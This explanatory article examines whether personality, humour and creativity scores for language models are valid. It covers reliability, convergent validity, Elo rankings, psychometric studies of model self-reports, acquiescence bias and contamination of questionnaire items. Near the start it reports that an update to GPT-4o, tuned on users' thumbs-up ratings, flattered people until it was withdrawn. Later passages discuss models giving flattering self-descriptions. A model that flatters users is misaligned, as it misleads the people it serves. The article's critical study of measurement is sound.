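# Do personality, humour and creativity metrics for language models measure what they claim to?

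## What would make a personality or humour score valid?

A language model is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A personality, humour or creativity metric turns some of that text into a score named after a human trait. The score may come from a questionnaire that the model fills in about itself, from people who rate its jokes, from a second language model that rates them instead, or from a formula that compares words. People use these scores to claim that one model is more agreeable than another, or that a new version is funnier than the old one, but those claims hold only if the score tracks the trait.

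Developers measure personality because users care about it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored the older model for paying customers within about a day, as Lambert recounts in *Lecture 13*. In April 2025, OpenAI had tuned an update to GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings, and the new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. Neither offline tests nor live trials had revealed the problem. In early 2025, Lambert guessed in *Character training*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, that the leading laboratories had ten or more private evaluations for every public one. He also thought users were extremely far from having a clear way to measure a change of personality.

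Outsiders have tried to measure the personality of language models. *Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) ranked 144 traits in each of nine models from competing companies, and the software toolkit *Feedback Forensics* (2025) comes with a website that tracks personality in popular models. Psychologists have also used their own instruments. Three psychologists at Mainz University compared the self-descriptions of seven models with those of 70 people, and the models came out as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable, according to the university's press release *Chatbots with personality?* (November 2026). A team from Cambridge and Google DeepMind tested 18 models, partly out of concern that a company could shape a chatbot's personality to make it more persuasive, according to Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*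 (2025).

### Constructs and reliability

Psychologists call a property a construct if a test is designed to measure it but nobody can observe it directly. Extraversion is a construct because, unlike height, it can't be checked with a tape measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to language models' abilities, such as mathematical reasoning, which researchers can only infer from scores on particular problems.

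The most familiar constructs in personality research are the Big Five, five broad traits on which people differ. Openness covers curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness covers order and self-discipline, and extraversion covers sociability and energy. Agreeableness is roughly warmth and willingness to cooperate. Neuroticism is a tendency towards worry and low mood, and researchers often report its opposite, emotional stability. Psychologists identified these traits by studying how people describe themselves and each other, so the same five dimensions may or may not distinguish one language model from another.

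Humour has no list of comparable standing. A model might count as humorous because its jokes make people laugh, because it can pick the funnier of two captions, because it jokes often, or because it describes itself as witty. A model, like a person, can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. The lack of an agreed definition is a common problem across AI testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, and the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested.

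Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when somebody repeats the measurement or changes its irrelevant details. Repetition matters for language models because most of them generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Irrelevant details can include the order of the answer options, the exact wording of the instructions and the choice of rater. *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), from the American Educational Research Association's testing standards, treats differences between qualified raters as a source of error in the score. A humour score that depends on which five people were on the panel is therefore unreliable, even if each of them would give the same marks again tomorrow.

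### Validity

A score is valid to the extent that it reflects the construct it is named after and supports the use people make of it. A score can be reliable without being valid. Suppose somebody measures humour by counting the exclamation marks in a model's replies to ten standard prompts, then repeats the count with fresh replies. The figures in this table are fictitious.

| Model | Exclamation marks, first run | Exclamation marks, second run | Replies that made readers laugh | Average words per reply |
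|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 10% | 220 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 30% | 160 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 20% | 90 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 40% | 40 |

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 when they match, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between the count's first and second runs is 1, so the count is perfectly reliable by this measure. But its correlation with readers' laughter is −0.8, and the model with the highest "humour score" amused the fewest people. The count's correlation with reply length is also 1, so for these four models the humour score measures how long their replies are.

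More data would not make an invalid score valid. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education distinguishes random error, which is unrelated to anything else, from systematic error, which consistently raises or lowers scores for reasons unrelated to the construct. Averaging over a thousand replies reduces random error but not systematic error.

The last two columns of the table correspond to two standard checks. Convergent validity is agreement between different ways of measuring the same construct, and the exclamation count lacks it because it does not match laughter. Discriminant validity is a low correlation between a measure and measures of different constructs, and the count lacks this too because it does not separate humour from length. The Cambridge and DeepMind team applied both checks to personality. According to Gates Cambridge, a model's extraversion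 score on one questionnaire should correlate strongly with its extraversion score on a second, and less strongly with its scores for the other four traits on that second questionnaire.

Well-known benchmarks can fail these checks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Ranking the models by their accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, gave results closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias figure in a commercial model's release, so a company could report progress on bias when its model had mainly become better at reasoning.

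Correlations between tests can be hard to interpret, though. Two humour tests may disagree because one is bad, or because one covers puns and the other satire. Desai and colleagues raise this problem for AI benchmarks generally, where the concepts are often vague and few tests have been validated well enough to be used to check others. Tests can also agree because they share a method. Desai and colleagues found that, in some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed with each other more than benchmarks on the same subject did. Similarly, two language models that rate jokes might agree because both favour long ones. Agreement is better evidence when the methods have little in common.

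Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as behaviour in a task. Gregory Serapio-García of the Cambridge team points out that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable in a questionnaire and then behave aggressively while performing a task. If that happened regularly, the agreeableness score would lack criterion validity for predicting how the chatbot treats customers.

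Which outcome a score should predict depends on how the score will be used. The textbook chapter *Reliability and Validity* (2018) imagines a psychologist who defines extroversion as having a loud voice and writes items such as "People say I talk too loudly." The test measures extroversion by that definition, and this becomes a problem only when somebody uses it to predict who would make a good telemarketer. Similarly, a model's humour score might be good enough for detecting that an update has made a chatbot more facetious when it gives legal advice, but useless for choosing a model to write sketches.

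Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that 53% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance.

### Four families of metric

In the same review, 81% of AI benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program checks the model's answer against the correct one. Jokes and personalities have no correct answer, so humour and personality metrics use other scoring methods.

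The oldest method is the self-report questionnaire. The model reads statements about itself, such as "I enjoy being the centre of attention", and rates each on a scale, typically from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The self-report score for a trait is the average rating across its statements. The method is easy to run and builds on decades of work on human subjects, but its only evidence is what the model writes about itself. The answers can also show what NCME calls response bias, a tendency to answer in a certain style, for instance by agreeing with everything or choosing whatever sounds most respectable.

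A judge model is a language model that rates or compares the outputs of other models. A researcher gives it a story, a joke or a conversation and asks how funny or warm the text is. In *Feedback Forensics*, an AI annotator compares two models' responses to the same prompt for each trait on a list. Scores from a judge are based on what a model writes rather than how it describes itself, and a judge can rate thousands of texts in an afternoon. The scores also reflect the judge's own tastes. Krishna and colleagues took their judge from the GLM family of models and left that family's finished chatbots out of the comparison, because judge models tend to favour their own output.

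Human ratings are the obvious first choice for measuring funniness, since a joke that amuses nobody is hard to call funny. But they are slow and expensive to collect, and people disagree far more about jokes than about arithmetic. In Bean and colleagues' review, 13% of benchmarks used human ratings at least in part and 17% used judge models.

Automatic formulas score responses without human readers. The most common in creativity research is word distance. A program represents each word as a long list of numbers, based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so the list for "cat" is more like the list for "dog" than the list for "treaty". The distance between two words measures how much their lists differ. If a test asks for ten unrelated nouns, the score is the average distance over all 45 pairs. Researchers use such scores as a sign of divergent thinking, which means producing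 many different and unusual ideas in response to an open prompt. The calculation always gives the same score for the same words, but it would also give a high score to ten nouns picked at random from a dictionary.

### From choices to a ranking

Human and AI raters often use scales inconsistently. One person may give a 7 out of 10 to an output that another gives a 5, and the same person's scores may drift over a day. Many studies therefore use pairwise comparison, in which the rater sees two outputs and says only which has more of some quality. Researchers often turn thousands of these choices into a ranking with the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players.

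Every competitor starts with the same rating, often 1000. Before a contest between A and B, the ratings imply a probability that A will win:

expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

After the contest, A's rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

new rating of A = old rating of A + K × (actual result − expected result)

The actual result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change, and 32 is a common choice. If joke-writing model A is rated 1000 and model B is rated 1100, the 100-point gap gives A an expected result of 1 / (1 + 10^0.25), or about 0.36. If the rater prefers A's joke, A gains 32 × (1 − 0.36), about 20 points, and rises to 1020, while B drops to 1080. If the rater prefers the joke from B, the higher-rated model, B gains only about 12 points and A loses the same number.

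In an Elo update, one side gains the points the other loses, so the average rating stays the same. A rating therefore only shows how a model compares with the others in a humour tournament. If every model became twice as funny, no rating would change. The formula also uses only the rater's choices, not the reasons for them, so a rater who prefers longer jokes will produce a stable ranking by length.

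Krishna and colleagues made the 144 traits compete within each model, rather than making models compete with each other. They told the model to adopt one of two traits, such as "poetic" or "structured", without announcing its choice, then had the judge read the reply and decide which trait the model had picked. They ran this 10,256 times per model, or roughly 142 contests for each trait. "Poetic" ranked 29th of the 144 in GPT-4o and 124th in its successor, GPT-5.1. That drop fits users' complaints that the newer model was colder. But the ranks reflect how often each model chose to be poetic when it had an alternative, so a model that ranked "poetic" last could still write better verse on request than one that ranked it first.

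### A funnier model, perhaps

Many of the hardest cases for these metrics arise when a developer changes a model and wants to know whether the change worked. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer first sets by training the model to predict large amounts of text. Fine-tuning is further training, on chosen examples or rewards, that changes how the model behaves. With examples, the developer collects replies of the desired kind and adjusts the weights to make similar replies more likely. With rewards, the model's own replies are scored, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour those that scored well. Character training is fine-tuning that aims at a particular personality or manner. Lambert contrasts it with telling the model how to act in the prompt, which works surprisingly well but is not stable. Fine-tuning lasts longer, but because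 the model uses the same weights for every task, it can also change behaviour that the developer didn't mean to change.

In an invented example, a team fine-tunes its chatbot to be funnier and tests it before and after. Its average answer on a questionnaire with items such as "I make people laugh" rises from 3.1 to 4.4 out of 5. A judge model compares pairs of jokes, one from each version, and picks the new version's joke 70% of the time, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 147 points. The team then shows 400 such pairs to human raters, one pair to each person, and they prefer the new version's joke 204 times, close to the 200 expected by chance. When an engineer asks each version for a joke a hundred times in a row, the old version produces 71 different jokes and the new one produces 12.

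Two of the three scores went up, so the head of the team wants to announce a funnier chatbot. The engineer objects that language models produced both of those scores, and that no human rater saw enough jokes to notice the repetition. Which of the three scores, if any, measured humour?

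## How is a personality test given to a language model, and what is the best case for it?

Researchers usually test a language model's personality with questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. The most thorough case that the resulting scores can be valid comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), in which Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues at Cambridge and Google DeepMind tested 18 models. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

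### From an item to a score

Psychologists call each statement in a questionnaire an item. The team used two Big Five questionnaires. The IPIP-NEO has 300 items, 60 for each trait, and the Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44. One of the BFI's extraversion items is "I see myself as someone who is talkative".

The researchers put each test item inside a written prompt. The prompt begins with an instruction to answer in a way that matches a short biography, for example of somebody who loves mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter. A phrase such as "Thinking about the statement" follows, and then the item. The prompt ends with the answer scale, which for the BFI runs from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly").

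Before a model writes its answer, it calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, including each of the five numbers. This example uses invented probabilities to show how a researcher could score the talkative item.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2% | 8% | 20% | 55% | 15% |

The simplest method is to take the most probable answer, which is 4. Serapio-García and colleagues did this, reading the probabilities directly for Google's PaLM models and using software that limited the other models to the permitted answers.

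Alternatively, a researcher can let the model answer many times, with chance deciding each answer according to the probabilities, and take the average. With enough repeats the average approaches 3.73, which is the sum of each answer multiplied by its probability:

(1 × 0.02) + (2 × 0.08) + (3 × 0.20) + (4 × 0.55) + (5 × 0.15) = 3.73

A researcher who can see the probabilities can calculate this figure without repeats. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared the two approaches in the seven models whose probabilities were available. After 30 repeats of each item, the averages correlated with the calculated figures at 0.999. Taking only the most probable answer loses more information. A model that gives 51% to "4" and 49% to "2" would score 4, although its average answer would be 3.02.

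Before averaging the answers to the extraversion items, the researcher has to reverse some of them. Agreeing with an item about being quiet, for example, indicates less extraversion, so the researcher subtracts that answer from 6, which turns a 5 into a 1.

Serapio-García and colleagues gave the model each item separately, with no record of its other answers. Earlier researchers had given models entire questionnaires at once, and Gates Cambridge reports that this skewed the results because each answer built on the previous one. But people remember their earlier answers, so the procedure differs from the one psychologists use.

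The wording of the items can also be a poor fit. "I am the life of the party" suits a person, but language models don't go to parties. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) assessed how well the items in five Big Five questionnaires suit what the test should measure, which is called content validity. The original human items fell short, but items adapted for language models could reach an adequate standard. Serapio-García and colleagues kept the human wording.

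### The unit of analysis

Psychologists validate a questionnaire by studying how people differ. To find out whether two extraversion tests agree, they give both to a large group and check whether the people who score high on one also score high on the other. One person's scores can't show a correlation, so anybody who wants to validate a test on language models must decide what counts as a person, which statisticians call the unit of analysis.

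Repeating a test on one model produces plenty of data but little variation. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that, over 20 repeats of the BFI, GPT-5's extraversion scores had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.37, compared with 0.90 among people. For openness, the figures were 0.17 and 0.66. The repeats differ by chance, much as one person might hesitate between a 3 and a 4, so they shouldn't be counted as 20 separate respondents. Contreras collected 258,097 answers from 25 models but weighted them so that each model counted once, which left an effective sample of 25.

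If each model counts as a person, the respondents may be too similar to validate a test on, even though they are different programs. Zierahn and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families, and differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. Across models, scores for four of the Big Five traits had correlations of at least 0.92 with one another, so the questionnaire barely distinguished those traits. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) covered 50 models and 45 questionnaires, on subjects from values to well-being, and found that models differed mainly along one dimension. Even these differences may come from habits of answering, as *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) concludes.

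*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) is more favourable to comparing models. It found that differences between models explained substantial variation in the answers, even among models from the same company, and that these differences were stable enough across repeated tests to help identify a model. The two findings could both be right, because a model's scores can be stable enough to identify it even if they differ only slightly from other models' scores. A model was harder to recognise from its answers in another language.

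The remaining option is to have one model play many people. Serapio-García and colleagues combined 50 biographies with five introductory phrases and five versions of the answer scale to make 1,250 simulated profiles. Each model answered 419 items under every profile, giving 523,750 answers per model. Because the same profiles took every questionnaire, the researchers could check whether a profile that scored high on extraversion in the IPIP-NEO also did so in the BFI.

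Because the model answers the questionnaire as 1,250 different characters, its answers can form a sensible pattern and still reveal little about the model itself. The profiles also overlap heavily, because each biography appears in 25 of them. The team gave this duplication as one reason for not relying on factor analysis, the standard method for working out how many separate traits a questionnaire measures. Part of the variation between profiles comes from the wording of the instructions, and an ordinary reliability study would treat that variation as error.

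### Reliability across 1,250 profiles

The 18 models came from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Six were base models, which are trained only to predict text. The other 12 were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow instructions.

The team measured reliability by internal consistency, which treats the items for one trait as repeated measurements of the same thing. Its best-known statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For a trait with k items,

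α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the items / variance of the total score)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If profiles that agree with one extraversion item tend to agree with the others, the variance of the total score is much larger than the sum of the items' variances, and alpha approaches 1. Alpha is about 0 if the answers are unrelated and negative if they tend to cancel out. The team required alpha and two related statistics to be at least 0.70.

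GPT-4o and the largest instruction-tuned PaLM model, Flan-PaLM 540B (540 billion weights), had alphas of at least 0.95 on all five traits. The base models did far worse. PaLM 62B had an alpha of −0.55 for conscientiousness, while Flan-PaLM 62B, an instruction-tuned model of the same size, had one of 0.96. Size mattered less than instruction tuning, since the 70B base version of Llama 2 was as inconsistent as the 7B one.

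High alphas are easier to reach on a long questionnaire. If the average correlation between items is only 0.2 and the items vary equally, eight items give an alpha of 0.67, but 60 items give 0.94. The IPIP-NEO has 60 items per trait, so a trait's alpha can exceed 0.9 even when the answers to different items are only weakly correlated.

### Telling the traits apart

To test convergent validity, the team correlated each trait's IPIP-NEO score with its BFI score across the 1,250 profiles and required these correlations to average at least 0.60. To test discriminant validity, the team required the average correlation for matching traits to exceed the average for different traits, ignoring minus signs, by at least 0.40. The table gives results from Serapio-García and colleagues for six of the models. Some differences are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

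| Model | Alpha on the IPIP-NEO, lowest to highest trait | Correlation, same trait | Correlation, different traits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
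| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo shows why both checks are necessary. Its two scores for each Big Five trait agreed well, but its scores for different traits were not distinct enough to pass. Even for GPT-4o, the average correlation between different traits was 0.42. The Big Five also correlate in people, but only weakly.

All six base models failed both checks. Five instruction-tuned models clearly passed both: Flan-PaLM 62B and 540B, a version of Flan-PaLM 62B trained on more data, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o. Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini were borderline. Their differences are 0.42 and 0.43 in one of the preprint's tables, which is above the threshold, but 0.39 and 0.38 in another, which is below it.

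The result for GPT-4o doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding of Zierahn and colleagues that four traits merged into one, because the two studies used different units of analysis. A model can know that a shy librarian may be conscientious without being extraverted, and can answer accordingly. That doesn't mean that some models are themselves conscientious and others extraverted. The team's own explanation also points towards skill, since it suggests that the mechanisms that help models follow instructions and understand language also help them emulate personality. On that reading, the checks show which models can play a person well enough for a questionnaire to work on the character.

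### Predicting something else

To check criterion validity, Serapio-García and colleagues chose 11 scales from other questionnaires because research on people links each one to a Big Five trait. Agreeable people tend to report less aggression, for example, and open people tend to see themselves as creative. The larger instruction-tuned models mostly reproduced these patterns. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement, 0.73 with valuing conformity and 0.59 with valuing security.

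However, these outcomes are still self-reports. If the answers given for a profile describe it as agreeable and also deny getting into fights, they are consistent, but they don't show how it would behave in an argument. The team recognised that its tests might agree because they shared a method, so it added a writing task.

First, the researchers changed the prompts to request particular traits. They combined 104 adjectives with words such as "a bit" and "extremely" to set nine levels of each trait. A prompt for high extraversion might describe the respondent as extremely talkative and extremely energetic. Five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies produced 2,250 prompts. The questionnaire scores closely tracked the requested levels. Flan-PaLM 540B's median extraversion score was 1.07 at the lowest level and 4.98 at the highest, on a scale from 1 to 5.

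Next, the largest model in each of four families wrote social media posts under the same 2,250 prompts. The researchers passed the posts to Apply Magic Sauce, a program that estimates personality from text. Its estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The trait levels in the prompts also correlated with the estimates, most strongly for agreeableness in GPT-4o (0.89) and most weakly for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B (0.47).

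This is the study's best evidence, because a questionnaire and a social media post are very different ways to measure personality. It is also useful to a developer who wants to give a chatbot a personality through its prompt. If the prompt raises the chatbot's questionnaire score for extraversion, its posts will probably sound more extraverted too.

The comparison with people favours the models, though, because only the models were told what personality to show, such as being extremely anxious, before they filled in the questionnaire and wrote their posts. The prompts pushed questionnaire scores and posts in the same direction and covered the full range of each trait, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The posts may also have repeated the prompts. Among the most frequent words in Flan-PaLM 540B's posts at the highest level of neuroticism were "depressed" and "nervous", and both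 are on the researchers' list of adjectives for that trait. A harder test would leave the adjectives out of the prompts and check whether a model's ordinary questionnaire score predicts its ordinary writing.

Serapio-García is cautious about the work. He told Gates Cambridge that a chatbot might call itself agreeable and then act aggressively. This could happen even when the prompts stay the same. He also warned against "blindly trusting survey instruments" that psychologists developed for people. The published paper's abstract claims validity only for some models "under specific prompting configurations". Contreras later found that models' descriptions of themselves barely correlated with human ratings of their behaviour, which supports this caution.

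### Models beside people

People usually use a chatbot without putting a biography in the prompt, so they meet its default manner. The Mainz University study, published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026, is closer to that situation. Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff asked seven models to describe their own personalities in German. The models were ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 2, Orca 2, Phi-3 and Llama-3, all of them now dated. Each model rated statements about its self-esteem and the Big Five, then answered open questions about its interests, its hopes for the future and how it typically behaves under stress.

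The psychologists questioned each model ten times, which gave them 70 texts to compare with those of the 70 people. The models' profiles were fairly stable from one session to the next, with high conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. Because the 70 model texts come from only seven models, they are better evidence that these seven had something in common than of how language models differ.

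*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports a similar profile for GPT-5. The model averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with 3.55 and 3.04 for people. Its extraversion was close to the human average, so it was not just giving high marks for everything. Training may explain part of the pattern. When Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, the tuned versions scored higher on traits that people consider desirable.

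Comparing averages this way assumes that the same answer means the same thing from a person and from a model. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that an updated version of the BFI lacked it. A person who strongly disagrees that they worry a lot is drawing on years of experience. A model could give the same answer because its developer trained it to sound calm.

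In addition to using questionnaires, the Mainz team had ten people and six chatbots read the self-descriptions and judge each writer's personality. The human readers scored the models higher than the human writers on every trait, with an especially large gap for emotional stability. This agrees with the models' ratings of themselves. But the readers had seen only what each model wrote about itself, so they could confirm that it came across as calm, not that it would stay calm with an angry customer.

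## Do questionnaire scores reflect traits or habits of answering?

Some people agree with almost any statement in a questionnaire, which psychologists call acquiescence. Many also choose the answer that makes them look good, which is called social desirability. Language models may do both. When a model agrees that it stays calm under pressure, we can't tell from that answer alone whether it is describing how it usually behaves, agreeing out of habit or giving the flattering answer.

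### Agreeing with opposites

Psychologists guard against acquiescence with reverse-worded items, which describe the opposite end of the trait. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". Reversing the second answer gives 2, so the model's average extraversion score is a middling 3. The model would have looked extraverted, with a score of 4, if all the items were like the first, and introverted, with a score of 2, if they were all like the second.

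The two answers together can separate the habit from the trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treat each answer as a combination of the trait, a bias towards one end of the scale, and noise. A trait pushes the answers to opposite items apart, while a bias pushes them in the same direction. On a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3,

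trait = 3 + (answer to "talkative" − answer to "quiet") / 2

bias = (answer to "talkative" + answer to "quiet") / 2 − 3

The models in this table are invented.

| Model | "I am talkative" | "I am quiet" | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 4 | +1 |

Models A and C have the same estimated trait, although they gave different answers to both items. A person can be talkative with friends and quiet at work, so one pair of items is weak evidence. Researchers therefore apply the formulas to averages over many items.

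Sühr and colleagues, in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 for this habit. They gave each model a 50-item Big Five questionnaire that more than a million people had answered online. They measured "agree bias", which is the average score on ordinary items minus the average score on reverse-worded items after reversal. It is twice the bias in the formula above, and a program that always answered 5 would get 4. People averaged close to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had an agree bias of about 1.5, a difference from people that is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4's was 0.6, higher than that of 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

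Those models date from 2023. In the spring of 2026, Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, on the 300-item IPIP-NEO. Five gave the same number for every item. Some models were biased towards agreement and others towards disagreement. This counts against Sühr and colleagues' suggestion that models learn to agree because human raters reward agreement during training, since such training should push models in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues have no firm explanation.

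### How a habit inflates Cronbach's alpha

A habit of answering can also make a questionnaire look reliable. If all the items vary equally, Cronbach's alpha depends only on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between pairs of items after reversal, r:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A group of models could be equally extraverted but differ in how high they answer on any scale. A model that gives a high answer to one item will tend to give a high answer to the next. If the items correlate at 0.6 for this reason, a test of ten items, all worded in the extraverted direction, has an alpha of 6 / 6.4, or 0.94. That would normally count as excellent reliability, even though the models do not differ in extraversion.

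If five of the ten items are instead reverse-worded, then after their scores are reversed, two items with the same wording direction still correlate at 0.6, but two with opposite directions correlate at −0.6. Of the 45 possible pairs, 20 are of the first kind and 25 of the second, so the average correlation is about −0.07 and alpha falls to −1.67. Mixing the wording directions makes the models' answering habit detectable, though the habit is as strong as before.

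Meyer and colleagues examined 29 scales and tasks, five for the Big Five and 24 for willingness to take risks, and found that items agreed less when more of them were reverse-worded. The correlation was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. On scales with few or no reverse-worded items, the models' alphas, which measure how well items agree, ran from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced scales the items barely correlated, and alpha dropped as low as −0.52. The same thing happened in tasks that involve choices instead of self-description. If option B is always the riskier lottery, a model with a habit of choosing B will seem willing to take risks.

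The pattern held in all ten combinations of prompt and scoring method that the team tried, and it was about as strong in larger models as in smaller ones. The Big Five results hardly changed when the team left out reverse-worded items containing a negation, so trouble with the word "not" doesn't explain the pattern.

This problem doesn't explain the high alphas that Serapio-García and colleagues reported for GPT-4o. Between 40% and 60% of the IPIP-NEO's items for each trait are reverse-worded, so a habit of agreeing would have lowered those alphas. GPT-4o must have responded to the items' content, at least when it was playing a character. A strong habit of agreeing would, however, produce an alpha like the −0.55 for the base model PaLM 62B.

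### The share of bias in differences between models

Meyer and colleagues estimated how much of the difference between models comes from bias by comparing each model's average answer on ordinary items with its average on reverse-worded items, before reverse-scoring the latter. If models differ in the trait, those with high averages on one set should have low averages on the other, so the correlation across models will be negative. The correlation will be positive if they differ in bias. For neuroticism, it was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the 56 models.

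Under the team's assumptions, the share of variation due to bias is (1 + correlation) / 2. For neuroticism, this gives 9% of the variation between people and 84% of the variation between models. Across the five traits, the share ranges from 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

These percentages describe differences between models, not the make-up of any one model's score. If every developer trained its models towards the same manner, the models would differ little in personality, and a modest bias could account for most of the variation between them. The sample was also mostly small models. Of the 56 models, 46 were open, with 1 to 70 billion weights and a median of 7.5 billion. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Their correlations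 were positive but weaker than those of the open models, so 81–90% is probably too high for the best-known chatbots, although ten models are too few for a firm estimate.

Zierahn and colleagues measured a different share, finding that differences between models made up 3% of all the variation in their scores. That figure doesn't separate traits from bias. The two teams' percentages can't be multiplied, since they come from different samples of models. But both results weaken the case for ranking chatbots by personality, because the differences between models are small and habits of answering may account for many of them.

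A tester could change a model's profile by choosing which items to include. For example, a company whose chatbot tends to agree with statements could make it look more sociable by dropping the items about being quiet. Meyer and colleagues calculated each profile twice, once from ordinary items and once from reverse-worded ones. The two profiles nearly matched for the average person but often differed for models, including Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. The average bias across these tests was 0.09 for people, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones.

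The team also found that a model's bias was fairly stable within one type of questionnaire. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* found that answers can help to identify a model, but a stable habit of answering could identify a model just as well as a stable trait could. The study claims only to have found patterns of response, not personalities.

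### Flattering answers

Reverse-worded items do not detect socially desirable answering. A model that always gives the flattering answer will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", as a calm person would, so the formulas above would count its answers as a trait.

Many models' self-descriptions are flattering. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had neuroticism scores slightly lower than GPT-5's and well below the human average. All three models averaged between 4.2 and 4.3 for agreeableness, compared with 3.66 for people. The models scored similarly on these two traits despite spanning several years of development.

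Psychologists sometimes measure social desirability with a "lie scale", which asks about minor misdeeds that almost everybody has committed, such as cheating at a game. Someone who denies them all is probably trying to make a good impression. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* reports that GPT-4o scored high on the lie scale of the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire. But a language model that denies having cheated at a board game may be telling the truth. Real people in an earlier survey also had higher lie scores than the Spanish population that GPT-4o simulated.

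Questionnaires may also appear in models' training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models had memorised the items and scoring rules of common questionnaires, and whether they could adjust their answers to reach a target score. Most of the models showed signs of contamination on questionnaires including the BFI. A model trained on the scoring key could answer opposite items consistently without having a consistent manner. Meyer and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the tests may explain why models were less biased on personality tests than on more obscure tests of risk-taking.

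A flattering answer can still be accurate. If a developer has trained a chatbot to be patient, "I am patient" is both the desirable answer and a fair description. When instruction tuning raises a model's scores on desirable traits, as Zierahn and colleagues found, the scores don't show whether the tuning changed the model's behaviour, its description of itself, or both.

### Five traits or some other pattern

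Researchers call the number of separate traits behind a set of answers, and the way the items group under them, its factor structure. Factor analysis looks for items whose answers rise and fall together and attributes each group to an unobserved factor. In its simplest form, with one factor,

answer to an item = loading × factor + error

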